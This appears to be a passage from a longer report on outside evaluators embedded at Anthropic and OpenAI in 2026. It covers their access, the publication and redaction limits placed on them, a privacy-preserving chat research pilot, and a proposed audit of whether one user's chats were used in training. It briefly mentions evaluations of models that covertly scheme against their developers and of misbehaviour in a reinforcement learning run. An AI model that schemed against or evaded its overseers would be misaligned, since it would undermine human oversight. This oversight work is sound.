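In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that staff from the evaluator METR would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings.

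The table shows the evaluators' assignments, as described in their own posts, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

| Evaluator | Company and period | Subject | Material it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic, from October 2026 | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use |
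| Apollo Research | OpenAI, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of changes to training |
| METR | OpenAI, first phase | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |
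| Transluce | OpenAI, six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |

None of these assignments includes checking whether a model was trained on a user's chats. Some evaluators will see training data, which OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, lists among the resources they may receive. But they will receive it to study how models behave. An evaluator working on Apollo Research's questions would have no reason to look for Thom's conversations and might not recognise them.

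The access is also narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive offered evaluators in September. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to that. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Conversations with staff would matter a great deal in a dispute about training data, because an engineer may know of a file that is not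 recorded in any log.

Claimants also face limits on what evaluators may publish. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both the non-sofic group and the Navier–Stokes proof came from models that OpenAI had not yet released, so under the same rule an auditor could have investigated either dispute at the time but not published the answer. Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can raise disagreements with that committee.

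Сизов reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in certain categories, including customer data. A finding about a claimant's chats might fall into that category, although the claimant could consent to its release. The first big test of these redactions concerned another subject, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions.

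A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic said the missing details could help its competitors. That reason would apply to its training methods, but hardly to a one-line answer about whether a model was trained on a particular user's chats.

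One of OpenAI's rules would be worth copying. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research may publish something it learned in conversation with employees only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can report the refusal. Sellke emailed Thom a brief denial without reasons. For a formal statement, someone at OpenAI would have had to decide exactly what the company would confirm, for instance about derived data.

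### Research on chats in bulk

Anthropic has also let outsiders study its users' conversations, in a pilot it describes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Claude read the conversations and answered the questions, and software grouped similar answers. The researchers received each group's description and size but never saw a conversation.

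The system is designed so that nobody can trace one user. It drops any group with too few people or conversations, and Anthropic's staff checked every remaining description before release. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). This is reassuring for users, but a claimant needs someone to find one particular person's chats. The pilot also covered only what people typed into Claude, not what Anthropic later trained on.

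Still, the pilot offers practical lessons for searching chats with an AI model. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one even where there is almost nothing to find. An AI reviewer that had to describe how each chat relates to a lemma would probably produce thousands of false leads, so it should be able to answer "not at all". Some questions also worked well on a public collection of chats but gave misleading results on Claude's chats, so an auditor should test a search on the same kind of material as the real files.

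### How an audit of one claim could work

Nobody yet offers an audit for a single user, but a workable one could combine parts of existing practice. Suppose the mathematician believes that a model learned an unpublished lemma from chats in March.

The mathematician gives a neutral examiner a sealed claim containing the exported chats, the accounts and products involved, the disputed output, and a list of everyone else who knew the lemma. They also say whether they claim that staff read the chats, that the company trained on them, or both. The company files its own sealed statement, giving the model's version, the date of its last training data and the grounds for any denial. Neither side sees the other's statement until both are filed, so neither can adjust its account to fit.

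The company freezes the relevant records by suspending deletion of training files, logs, account settings and checkpoints, and gives the examiner a list of them with a hash of each. The freeze should be narrow. For several months in 2025, a court order in the *Times* case made OpenAI keep even chats that users had deleted, although those users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. For one claim, keeping the claimant's account records and the files behind the disputed model for perhaps 90 days would be enough.

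The two sides would choose a neutral examiner with no financial stake in the company, and a third party would decide if they could not agree. The company could object to a candidate on security grounds, but it should not have the final say that OpenAI has over Transluce's staff. The examiner would need a data engineer and a mathematician. In a federal lawsuit, a judge can already appoint a neutral expert. Outside court, the company would have to agree to the audit or a regulator would have to require it.

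In an agreed search, the examiner starts with the questions that take the least work to answer. If the last training data predates the chats, or reliable records show that the company excluded every relevant account, the examiner may not need to search any text to determine whether the chats were used in training. Otherwise, the examiner searches the frozen files for exact passages and then for paraphrases. The examiner does this on the company's premises but uses their own software, so that the company doesn't decide what counts as a match.

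The staff who help with the search should not know which lemma is in dispute. The examiner could mix it with nine others that other mathematicians wrote for the audit. If the search found equally good matches for four of those nine, a match for the disputed lemma would be weak evidence. The examiner should also plant some reworded chats in a copy of the files to measure how many the search misses.

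**A limited report.** The claimant receives one of five answers:

- The dates rule out training on the chats.
- The company excluded the chats.
- The chats, or material made directly from them, were in the training set of a named model.
- The search found nothing, with a list of the files searched and the share of planted chats it missed.
- The records cannot answer the question, with the point at which the trail ends.

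The report would not include other people's chats or details of how the company trains its models. The company could ask for redactions in the supporting evidence, but not in the answer to whether the training set contained the claimant's chats. If the answer were yes, the claimant could decide whether to press for a retraining experiment.

Two specialists working for 15 days at $2,000 a day each would cost $60,000. That is reasonable for a dispute over a famous theorem, but 10,000 such audits would cost $600 million, so most claims would have to end at the first stage. If automatic checks of dates and account settings resolved 95% of them, the remaining 500 audits would cost $30 million. A company could pay for these and charge claimants a modest fee, refundable unless the claim was frivolous, to discourage people who had noticed only a general likeness.
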